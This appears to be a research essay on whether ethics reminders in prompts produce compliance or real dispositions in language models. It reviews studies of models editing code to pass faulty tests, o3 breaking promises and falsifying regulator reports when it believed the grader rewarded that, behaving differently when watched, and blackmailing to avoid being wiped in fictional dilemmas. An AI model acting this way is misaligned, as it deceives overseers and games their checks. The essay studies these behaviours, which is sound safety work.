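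"Don't cheat" is an order as well as a moral reminder, and "do your own work" could bring the same norm to mind because teachers say it before exams. That request also clarifies the task, since a model may have had no way to tell that a shortcut was off limits. GPT-6 Astra cheated so little after the request that a moral message could hardly have reduced its cheating further.

Sterner warnings also reduce cheating more. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) gave 22 models hacking exercises. The models cheated in 37.1% of their successful solutions without a warning, 14.7% with a standard warning and 5.9% with a severe one. A severe warning states much the same norm as a standard one but shows more clearly how much the prompt's writer cares, so this too looks like compliance. A few models cheated slightly more after a warning.

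A moral statement that gives no order can also have an effect. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) tested 18 models in Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. A model could tell its opponent it would choose one side and then choose the other. Adding "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced this deception in eight of the models. About one such result in 18 tests would be expected by chance, so the effect is real for some models. The study did not compare the reminder with a plain request not to lie, so the moral content may not have been necessary.

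### Repeating the words of an instruction

*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* compared rules given alone with the same rules plus reasons. Its author, Hiroki Fukui, is a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders. Fukui writes that some of them master the vocabulary of a treatment programme without changing their behaviour, which clinicians regard as a warning sign. Fukui wanted to know whether models do something similar.

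The study covers more than 600 simulations with Llama 3.3, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Japanese and English. In each, ten copies of a model talked in a group for 16 turns while a scripted facilitator moved from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. The copies could speak to the group, whisper to one another or write a private monologue. Their prompts contained either no ethical instruction, a few bare rules (such as not pressuring other members), the rules with reasons, or a description of the model as a thoughtful, empathetic person with good judgment.

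In Japanese, the gap between Llama's private and public text was larger with rules alone than with no ethical instruction, and adding reasons to the rules narrowed it. But these simulations came from the earlier study that suggested the pattern, so only the other three models could provide a new test of it. None of them showed the pattern, and neither did Llama in English. Even the prompts without an ethical instruction included a separate text about safe behaviour, which may have reduced the instructions' effect.

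Fukui also measured how much of an instruction's wording each model repeated, and counted phrases that suggest deliberation, such as "from her perspective". GPT-4o mini repeated the most in nearly every condition and deliberated the least, scoring 4 for deliberation in English compared with 44 for Sonnet. Sonnet scored higher partly because it wrote two and a half times as much, but it also used about four times as many of these phrases per thousand characters. Across the 24 combinations of model, language and instruction, repetition was not significantly related to deliberation ($r = -0.16$).

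Repeating the language of an ethics reminder doesn't show that a model has weighed the issue. Phrases that suggest deliberation are also weak evidence that it has internalized a norm, because training can reward them as easily as it rewards moral vocabulary.

Fukui's main conclusion is that the form of an ethical instruction matters only for models that deliberate a lot. This conclusion depends largely on Sonnet, whose private and public text differed most after the rules with reasons and least after the description of a good person. With only 15 simulations per group, none of the planned comparisons for Sonnet was significant after correction for the number of tests.

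### How much depends on the prompt

Chang and colleagues estimated how much of a model's apparent character comes from its prompt. They combined five models with five personas, or descriptions in the prompt of the character to adopt: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The 25 combinations answered questions and judged one another's answers for kindness. They answered without being told that their answers would be judged or by what criteria, so they could not tailor them to the test.

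Each combination received a score $t$, which gives more weight to judges that score well themselves. Chang and colleagues then divided the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(t) = \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(t\mid m)]}_{79\%} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[t\mid m])}_{21\%}$$

Here $m$ is the underlying model. The 21% comes from differences between the five models' average scores, and Chang and colleagues take it as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. The 79% comes from differences among a single model's scores as its persona changes, so they attribute it to the persona.

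The 79% is probably too high as an estimate of the personas' own effect. It includes everything that the models' averages do not explain, such as measurement error and differences in how each persona affects different models. It also depends on the choice of personas, since five similar ones would have produced a smaller share. Variance also exaggerates the contrast because it squares the differences. Measured by standard deviation, the spread between models is about half as large as the spread between personas ($\sqrt{21/79} \approx 0.52$).

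A persona is also a much broader instruction than an ethics reminder, so the result does not show how much of a reminder's effect is compliance. It does show that a description in the prompt can change how kind a model's answers seem by more than switching models does. A kindness score from a single prompt mostly reflects things other than the model's disposition.

Chang and colleagues also compared prompting with training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426 for lovingness, the lowest of six, on a scale where 1500 is average. With a text describing a loving character in its prompt, it scored 1579. A version that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same text scored 1573 without that text in its prompt. The last two scores are nearly the same, but the first model goes back to 1426 if the operator deletes the text from its prompt.

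## Tests that separate compliance from disposition in language models

A model's weights determine the probability of every response to every prompt. A reminder changes only the prompt, so it can trigger a disposition the model already has but can't give it a new one.

A model's disposition is a pattern in how it responds across prompts, including prompts without a reminder. Doing whatever the prompt's writer seems to want is also a disposition, so the question is whether a reminder triggers a disposition to be honest or a disposition to comply.

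An average over many prompts can hide the difference between compliance and disposition. Suppose nine out of ten operators want true figures and the tenth wants false ones. A model that always gives operators what they want will report truthfully 90% of the time, and so will a model that makes random errors 10% of the time, whoever is asking. When the operator wants false figures, the first model never reports truthfully, while the second still does so 90% of the time. Researchers therefore have to vary what the operator seems to want and examine the results for each case separately.

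### Measuring what a model tends to do

Researchers often call a model's tendencies propensities, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines as systematic tendencies in behaviour, as distinct from capabilities, which concern what a model can do. For example, a researcher could measure risk aversion by asking a model to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes using system prompts to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 and scoring its answers. If a tendency changes with the system prompt, it depends on both the model and the prompt. Measuring it under one prompt is enough for a company that always uses that prompt, but it doesn't show how the model would behave for another operator.

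Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, measured dispositions through the advice that models give. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Ten people chose an action in each dilemma, and each of 25 models gave advice on it 20 times. When people split evenly on a dilemma, more than 90% of a model's answers to it still agreed with each other on average. But the models' descriptions of themselves predicted their advice poorly. For example, they often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive action.

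A model's advice to other people may not show what it does when it has its own task to finish. Ozer and Nti (2026) compared the two in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They first gave seven models work dilemmas that offered a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of its dilemmas. The models then worked as coding agents on 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An agent could pass all five tests only by breaking the specification or by editing the test file, which the instructions prohibited.

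GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, each time by changing its program to fit the faulty test. In the half of the earlier dilemmas where the researchers asked it to imagine having human impulses, it had refused 100 times and given moral reasons for 88 of those refusals. Neither the refusals nor the moral reasons predicted what it did on the programming task.

### Setting the norm against the apparent wish

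In a conflict test, the person in charge seems to want something that goes against the norm, as in Köbis and colleagues' requests to cheat.

The test works only if the wish is clear. In their coding tasks, Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification, but also that the task counted as done when all the tests passed, without saying which mattered more. After the main experiment, they added a sentence telling agents that the specification took priority and that they should leave a contradictory test failing and report it. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. Under the same conditions without that sentence, the five models that cheated had done so 88% of the time.

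Much of the apparent disposition to cheat therefore came from models guessing what an unclear instruction meant. The added sentence made a request without giving a moral reason, and it eliminated the cheating, so a moral reminder could not have reduced it further.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, even with the original prompt, and they reported the contradiction in 238 of 240 attempts. They may have a disposition to report such problems, or they may have guessed better what the operator wanted. To find out, a researcher would need to test them with an operator who plainly prefers a program that passes the tests and a report that doesn't mention the contradiction.

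Ozer and Nti also tried telling agents that a human auditor would review every change to the files. If a model cheats less after such a note, part of its restraint comes from being watched. In their preplanned analysis of five models, the note had no significant effect after correction for the number of tests. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of attempts without the note and 75% with it, and Kimi K3, which they added later, went from 57 of 60 attempts to 26. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed.

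The reasons models had given for refusing shortcuts wrongly predicted which of them the note would deter. It did not deter DeepSeek and Qwen, which had cited the risk of getting caught most often, but it did deter GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never given that as its main reason. However, the note may also have led models to think the operator cared more about following the rules, so its effect can't be attributed only to being watched.

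### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

When a prompt states a wish, the model may not believe it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They studied OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and high-scoring outputs become more likely.

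A model rewarded by a grader could learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Moral reminders create the same identification problem, with the experimenter in place of the grader.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because the preferences they wanted to test were false and often implausible, and a capable model might recognize the statement as a test. In one of their trials with prompts, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so it appeared to put users first while it was trying to please the grader.

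They therefore put the beliefs into o3's weights by fine-tuning. For each belief, another language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented the belief as fact. The documents described what the grader or someone else preferred but never showed a model acting on that preference, so that o3 could not just copy the behaviour.

At first, Højmark and colleagues taught models the preference of only one party. This failed, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may conclude that users like it too. It could then adopt the style to serve the users. They solved the problem by teaching each model that two parties wanted opposite things, and by training a second copy of the model on the reverse:

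$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature of the model's output, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often it appears. The first copy has read that the grader $G$ prefers the feature and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite. The second copy has read the reverse. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. Since both copies have read about the same feature, its salience should not produce a gap.

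They began with three matters of coding style that have no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which makes six pairs. With three style features and two directions for each pair, they trained 36 versions of o3 at each of four checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model in training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

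Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints in all three pairs that included the grader. The gaps in the other three pairs changed comparatively little. Later checkpoints are therefore unlikely to have just become better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened every gap. The growth was clear in two of the four evaluations the team examined most closely, but smaller and less certain in the other two.

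### Promises and the grader

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its coding task without it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and the results expected from three simple dispositions.

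| | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: keeps promises whoever wants what | Rarely | Rarely |
| Prediction: serves the developer | Rarely | Often |
| Prediction: serves the grader | Often | Rarely |
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint clearly fits the third prediction. Comparing its two copies shows that its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted, though the copy that broke 9% of its promises might, on its own, seem to have a norm of honesty. The early checkpoint's honesty depended much less on the grader. The pattern was similar in a second evaluation, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

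Both copies of the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than the checkpoint had before it read the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient, much as a moral reminder might. But in each copy, either the grader or the leadership wanted honesty, so some of the drop could also come from doing what that party wanted.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other evaluations, it failed for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. They think this version had learned its role less well. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained in a way that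 taught it to cheat on coding tests. That version's average gap in the grader's favour on one feature was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The experiment is strong evidence that a model can behave well because it thinks its evaluator wants that. It is weaker evidence about how common this is, because it follows one training run of one model and mostly uses short coding tasks. Safety training might have changed the result. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have had unintended effects on the model, though these would not easily explain why the gap grew during training.

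It also leaves open how moral reminders work. A reminder usually comes from a user or an operator, and a model that tries to satisfy its grader may give little weight to what they want. The model might still act on a reminder if it treated the reminder as evidence of how the grader would score the answer.

To test this with Højmark and colleagues' method, a researcher could add a moral reminder to the promise evaluation for both copies of the late checkpoint. If the reminder works by hinting at the grader's wishes, it should have little effect on the copy that is already sure the grader wants the task done. If that copy breaks far fewer promises after the reminder, salience is a better explanation, unless the copy concludes that this task has a different grader.

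### A reminder experiment with five conditions

A researcher who can't retrain a model can still learn a good deal by prompting it. Suppose a model reads the maintenance records of 40 lifts and reports how many had their safety inspection on time. The records show that 31 did, and the prompt mentions that the branch gets a bonus for 36 or more. The model cheats if it reports more than 31. The researcher can identify every false report, unlike in experiments where people report the result of a private die roll.

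The researcher adds one of the following to the prompt:

1. No message.
2. Neutral text of the same length as the moral message, for example about the format of the records.
3. A bare request to report the number that the records show.
4. A moral reason without a request, such as "People trust these figures with their lives, and inflating them would be dishonest."
5. The same moral reason, followed by a statement that the branch manager would still like to see at least 36.

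The bare request serves the same purpose as in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's public goods game, and the manager's wish is a demand treatment. To interpret the fifth condition, the researcher also needs a group that reads the manager's wish without the moral reason. The table gives cheating rates for four imaginary models.

| Invented cheating rates (%) | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
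| No message | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Neutral text | 61 | 59 | 33 | 60 |
| Bare request | 12 | 30 | 31 | 15 |
| Moral reason | 38 | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Moral reason and contrary wish | 83 | 22 | 34 | 50 |
| Contrary wish alone | 84 | 70 | 35 | 80 |

Model A behaves as the compliance explanation predicts. The moral reason lowers cheating by 22 points, less than half as much as the request does, as we would expect if the reason only hints at what the request states outright. When the manager asks for a high figure, the moral reason makes almost no difference (83% compared with 84%).

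In model B, the moral reason reduces cheating more than the request does, although the request is a clearer sign of what the operator wants. The reason also lowers cheating from 70% to 22% when the manager wants a high figure. These results favour the explanation that the reason makes a norm salient, but the model could still be complying with its developer's wishes. Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests, and the words about people's lives may be a cue that the developer would want a refusal here.

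Model C cheats less after any added text, so its result provides no evidence about morality. Without the neutral text for comparison, a researcher would have attributed a 28-point reduction to the moral reason.

Model D shows a mixture of compliance and disposition. The moral reason lowers cheating by 42 points when nobody has expressed a wish, and by 30 points when the manager has. If the manager's statement leaves no doubt about what the manager wants, those 30 points can't come from the model guessing what is wanted. The other 12 may have come from such a guess. This calculation assumes that the norm is equally strong in both cases, but the manager's pressure might weaken it.

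A model with a firm norm of honesty would also comply with a bare request to be accurate, so compliance is not evidence against such a norm.

Wording with no moral content can have large effects in real models too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found several cases in which morally irrelevant text in the prompt led models to behave immorally. In a chess task in *CheatBench*, an agent could cheat by consulting a chess program. The researchers first told the agent that the test measured the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. When they changed this to playing against "other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% of games to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. The new wording made the task look possible without mentioning honesty.

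### Fresh conversations, new wordings and no reminder

People remember taking part in an honesty experiment, so researchers usually have to put different people in each condition. A model can do the same task under every condition without remembering the others, if each run starts a new conversation. Reusing a conversation can change the results considerably. Ozer and Nti asked seven models to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and measured how steeply they discounted the later ones. A sentence saying that the model was under pressure multiplied this discount rate by 2.8 in a new conversation, and by 12.6 when the model had already answered the questions earlier in the same conversation.

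Ozer and Nti think a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. If so, the repetition is a demand characteristic, and a researcher who asked for a report, added a moral reminder and asked again would overestimate the reminder's effect. Products that remember earlier conversations cause a similar problem. In a pilot study using the first author's account, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the question, "Is this connecting to your reward hacking paper?"

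Testing new wordings is also cheap. A reminder that works by making a norm salient should still work when rephrased, so an effect that depends on one phrase is suspicious. Testing ten wordings of each message in the lift experiment, with 20 runs per wording, would take 1,200 runs. That would cost about $28 at the price Ozer and Nti paid for their coding tasks, which was $14.23 for 600 runs. Running a single wording of each message 200 times would be much less informative. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models tend to give the same answer to the same prompt, so the extra runs would mostly measure the effect of that one wording more precisely.

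Removing the reminder is the easiest test, but it is informative only within a single conversation. A new conversation retains nothing of the reminder, so the result is known in advance. Within one conversation, a researcher can let the model give a few honest reports after a reminder, then delete the reminder and keep the reports. If the model stays honest, it may be following the example of its own earlier answers. If it starts cheating, its earlier honesty depended on the reminder.

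These tests don't help if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models distinguish internally between evaluation and ordinary use. A moral reminder next to an obvious temptation may look like a test, and the model may then be honest because it thinks evaluators want honesty. The manager's contrary wish doesn't prevent this, since it may look like bait. But suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour. In *CheatBench*, agents cheated in 74.6% of runs in which they voiced a suspicion that the task was testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. Agents may voice suspicion most in the tasks where cheating is most tempting, so this difference doesn't show that suspicion increases cheating. Recognizing an experiment can also create an effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026),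 which covers seven classic psychology experiments, found that some of the classic results appeared in models only if the prompt named the experiment. Researchers can't rely on transcripts to find the affected runs, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine what a reminder changes inside a model. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or part of a word in the text. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and look for a direction that separates, say, toxic text from harmless text.

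Most of this work concerns moral self-correction, in which a prompt asks a model to make its answer less biased or less offensive. The prompt is usually both a request and a moral reminder. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, studied it in Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The instructions improved the model's answers but barely changed its hidden states. On a scale from 0 to 2 that measured how close the hidden states were to toxicity, the best value with the instructions was about 0.98 and the worst was about 1.03. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed that moral self-correction is superficial, because the instruction gives the model a shortcut to an acceptable answer but leaves most of the immoral content in its hidden states.

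*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested whether models recognize what they have corrected. The instruction helped Mistral 7B avoid stereotypes. On questions about age, for example, the share of unbiased answers rose from 59% to 87%. But for four of the six kinds of bias tested, self-correction made the model worse at naming the group that a text stereotyped. The model was also worse at picking the less toxic of two of its own answers than its success in reducing toxicity would suggest.

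We would expect this from a model that produces the requested kind of answer without applying a standard. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because acting on a standard and judging examples by it are different skills. People often speak politely without being able to say which of two sentences is ruder. The small change in the hidden states is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a small shift in the right direction can be enough to change what a model writes.

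Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that such movements do matter. Six small models continued a text or described an action, then revised their answers. They were prompted to make the text less toxic, more toxic, more moral or less moral, or, as a neutral comparison, only more concise. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each answer and subtracted the original answer's average from the revised answer's. They call the difference a prompt-induced shift.

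Lee and colleagues compared these shifts with directions they had found separately, by subtracting the average hidden state for toxic texts from the average for harmless texts, and the average for immoral actions from the average for moral ones. The shifts aligned with these directions much more closely than random directions or the shift from the neutral prompt did, and prompts with opposite aims produced shifts with opposite signs. The match held when they built the directions from unrelated collections of text.

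They then added the shift directly to the hidden states of models that had not received the self-correction prompt:

$$\text{new hidden state} = \text{old hidden state} + \alpha \, r \, \frac{\text{shift}}{\lVert \text{shift} \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps only the direction of the shift, $r$ is the typical size of a hidden state in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. At its most effective setting, the intervention reduced toxicity more than the prompt did in all six models. The internal change is therefore a cause of the improved text, so the instruction does more than the small differences found by Liu and colleagues suggested.

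### Why an internal shift does not identify a norm

The same models also followed requests to be immoral. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to revise an action so that it observed the social norm, the average estimated probability that the action observed the norm rose from 0.87 to 0.99. When they asked it to violate the norm, the probability fell from 0.88 to 0.09. The other five models followed the request to violate the norm at least as closely. In this simple conflict test, the models followed the request rather than the norm. But they were only describing what a character might do, so the result doesn't show that they lack the norm themselves.

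Asking the models to be toxic, offensive and harmful raised the toxicity of their text by only 0.07 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding that the text must include hate speech, personal attacks or profanity raised it by 0.58 to 0.85. Requests for harmless text worked nearly as well without a similar order as with one. The models seem to have a tendency to avoid toxic language, which a firm enough command overrides.

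The shift in hidden states would look much the same whether the prompt worked as a request or as a reminder of a norm. Lee and colleagues measured the shift over the words of the answer, and the hidden states of a more moral answer should resemble those of other moral text whatever led the model to write it. Adding the shift to the model shows that the direction influences what the model writes, but not what normally moves the model in that direction. Someone who wants to please an operator and someone who cares about honesty both have to represent what an honest report would be before they can write one.

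To tell compliance from disposition, researchers would need to look at an earlier step in the model's computation. They could use prompts in which what the operator wants conflicts with what is right to search for a separate direction in its activations for each. They could then remove the direction for what the operator wants while the model reads a moral reminder. If the reminder stopped working, its effect would depend on the model's representation of what the operator wants.

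Some evidence suggests that models have such a representation. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that pushing the model away from this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A direction for what is right would be harder to interpret. Models learn about morality from text in which people approve and disapprove of things, so a direction that seems to represent what is right might only represent what people would approve of. Researchers could check this with stories in which nearly everyone approves of something wrong.

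## Training a model to act well without the reminder

To get the effect of an ethics reminder without the reminder, a developer has to change the model's weights. This is the closest a model comes to what Kelman called internalization, acting on one's own values whether or not anyone is watching. But a model that behaves well unprompted after training may have learned a narrow rule for situations like those in its training data, or a habit of giving evaluators what they want, rather than a general standard.

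### Deleting the guiding text before training

In the most direct method, a guiding text is present while the model writes its answers and absent while the model learns from them. A developer could apply it to the model that reports lift inspections, which can earn its branch a bonus by inflating the figure:

1. The developer writes many prompts that offer a chance to misreport.
2. The developer adds a guiding text to each prompt, for example that people trust these figures with their lives, and the model answers.
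3. A person or another model discards the dishonest answers.
4. The developer deletes the guiding text and pairs each remaining answer with the original prompt.
5. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that these answers become more likely after the original prompts.

If $x$ is the original prompt, $g$ the guiding text and $y$ an answer, the aim is roughly

$$P_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) \approx P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x, g).$$

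Even if the model gave honest answers in step 2 only to follow the reminder, it may give them for a different reason after fine-tuning. Testing it in a new conversation without the reminder is informative because some of the reminder's effect may remain in the weights.

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described an early version of the method in 2021 and called it context distillation. Their guiding text was a set of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Anthropic now trains its Claude models with related methods, using guiding texts that include parts of Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why.

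### Advice, reasons and fictional dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an agent reads a company's emails and learns that an employee who is about to wipe the model is having an affair, which it can threaten to reveal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away. The main test averages the rate of misbehaviour across three dilemmas, in which the model is tempted to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 22%.

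The researchers began with training data that closely resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted. For a second version, they added a guiding text while the model wrote its answers, then deleted that text before training. A third set did not tempt the model. In it, a user asks for advice on a situation where breaking a norm or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The table gives sizes in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

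| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Harmful actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, no guiding text | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, best guiding text | about 30 | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, guiding text, more data | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1% |

Every transcript in the first three sets showed a model resisting temptation, yet the set written without a guiding text hardly helped. Answers written with the guiding text more often discussed the model's values and obligations. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions.

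The advice set supports that conclusion, with a qualification. Claude drafted each answer under a guiding text, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting step, the rate of harmful actions in the test returned to 19%, so advice about dilemmas does little by itself. But the rewriting may have removed bad advice as well as changing the reasons, and nobody has compared answers with good reasons to answers without them that recommend the same action just as clearly.

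The most effective guiding text for the dilemmas was an instruction to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and argue openly against unjust rules, but to leave the final decision to humans. A model trained on the resulting answers could learn deference along with honesty. Its behavior in the blackmail dilemma would not show which of the two was responsible. The company's leaders have approved the wipe, so a model would let it go ahead whether it was respecting their decision or treating blackmail as wrong.

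### Why transfer is better evidence

Suppose that one model has learned never to use an affair as leverage, and another has become less willing to do harm for its own ends. Both score close to zero on the blackmail dilemma, so telling them apart requires a test that shares no surface details with the training data, such as a request to hide a safety fault. Only the second model should have improved on that test.

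Anthropic therefore also used an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misalignment in this audit, while the model trained on the small advice set had the best overall score. Similarly, among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on the test can leave a developer worse informed, because it lowers the measured rate of misalignment without lowering the actual rate much.

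Strikingly, training a model at Anthropic only on what to say changed what it did, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals in Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas did not carry over to its programming tasks. However, the Anthropic researchers tried many versions of their data while watching the dilemma scores, so they may have picked a set that happens to suit that test, though the audit is less open to this problem.

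Anthropic also trained models on documents describing the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, none of which contained example conversations. Training on a large set of these documents cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. A model might memorize such documents without acting on them, so Kutasov and colleagues compared experimental models and found that those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more training could improve recall and behaviour separately, which weakens this evidence.

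Less encouragingly, models answered the same questions differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A person who describes her employer's values accurately but gives different ones as her own has learned those values without adopting all of them. The comparison is loose, since a model's statements about itself are unreliable, but we would expect this gap if training had partly taught the model facts about a character called Claude.

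### How often training transfers

Later training could also undo the effect, but when Anthropic followed the documents with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, the improvement lasted and the models continued to get better. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but that this effect tended to disappear after the model's training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, models that had read about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models that had read about misaligned ones. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmlessness, which may have strengthened the documents' effect.

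Anthropic's researchers also differ in emphasis. Jack Lindsey, of the company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

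This is a general judgment, not an experimental result, but it comes seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* and from people who investigate such incidents. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues looked for methods that transfer, and report several that did not. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and warn that the methods may become less effective in more capable models. Together, the accounts suggest that broad transfer is possible but that a developer should not assume it. A company that has trained a model to be honest in expense reports would still need to test whether it is honest in safety reports.

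### Asking for bad behaviour during training

A training prompt can also keep a behaviour from generalizing. In inoculation prompting, the developer has training data that shows an unwanted behaviour and adds an instruction to behave that way. After training, the developer removes the instruction, and the model shows the behaviour less often than if it had trained on the same data without the instruction.

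In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed this with languages. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems, half answered in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples and nothing to the French ones, the trained model never answered in Spanish without that instruction.

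In this case the model could have learned that Spanish goes with the instruction and French goes without it. Another experiment rules out that explanation. Every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and every prompt contained the instruction to speak Spanish, so the data had no examples of what to do without it. When given new questions, the trained model still answered in English, but often in capitals, which the instruction had not mentioned.

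Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. A simplified calculation illustrates the idea. If a model chooses between Spanish and English, one step of training on a Spanish answer raises the model's internal score for Spanish in proportion to

$$1 - P(\text{Spanish} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 2% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The push towards Spanish is then 0.98 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about a twentieth as large. The capital letters are just as unlikely with the instruction as without it, so the model learns them almost as fast.

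Something similar may explain why students under pressure changed their minds less in Kelman's comic book experiment. People and models may learn less from their own behaviour when an instruction accounts for it.

The technique also works on more serious behaviour. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes becomes hostile in unrelated conversations, for example by promoting anti-human views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this hostility, though the model still wrote insecure code. A prompt of similar length and wording that did not mention the flaws in the code had no such effect. The effect therefore depends on what the instruction means, not just on the training prompt differing from the later one.

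Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, compared the technique with a reminder. They trained a small model, Qwen 2, on programming solutions that all cheated by producing the answer to one visible test and failing on other inputs. They tested four inoculation prompts, which asked for such solutions during training. They trained another copy on ordinary prompts and, only after training, added a reminder to write a general solution. All four inoculation prompts worked better than the reminder. With two of them, the model did better than before training, even though every solution it was trained on cheated.

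### What the surprise explanation leaves out

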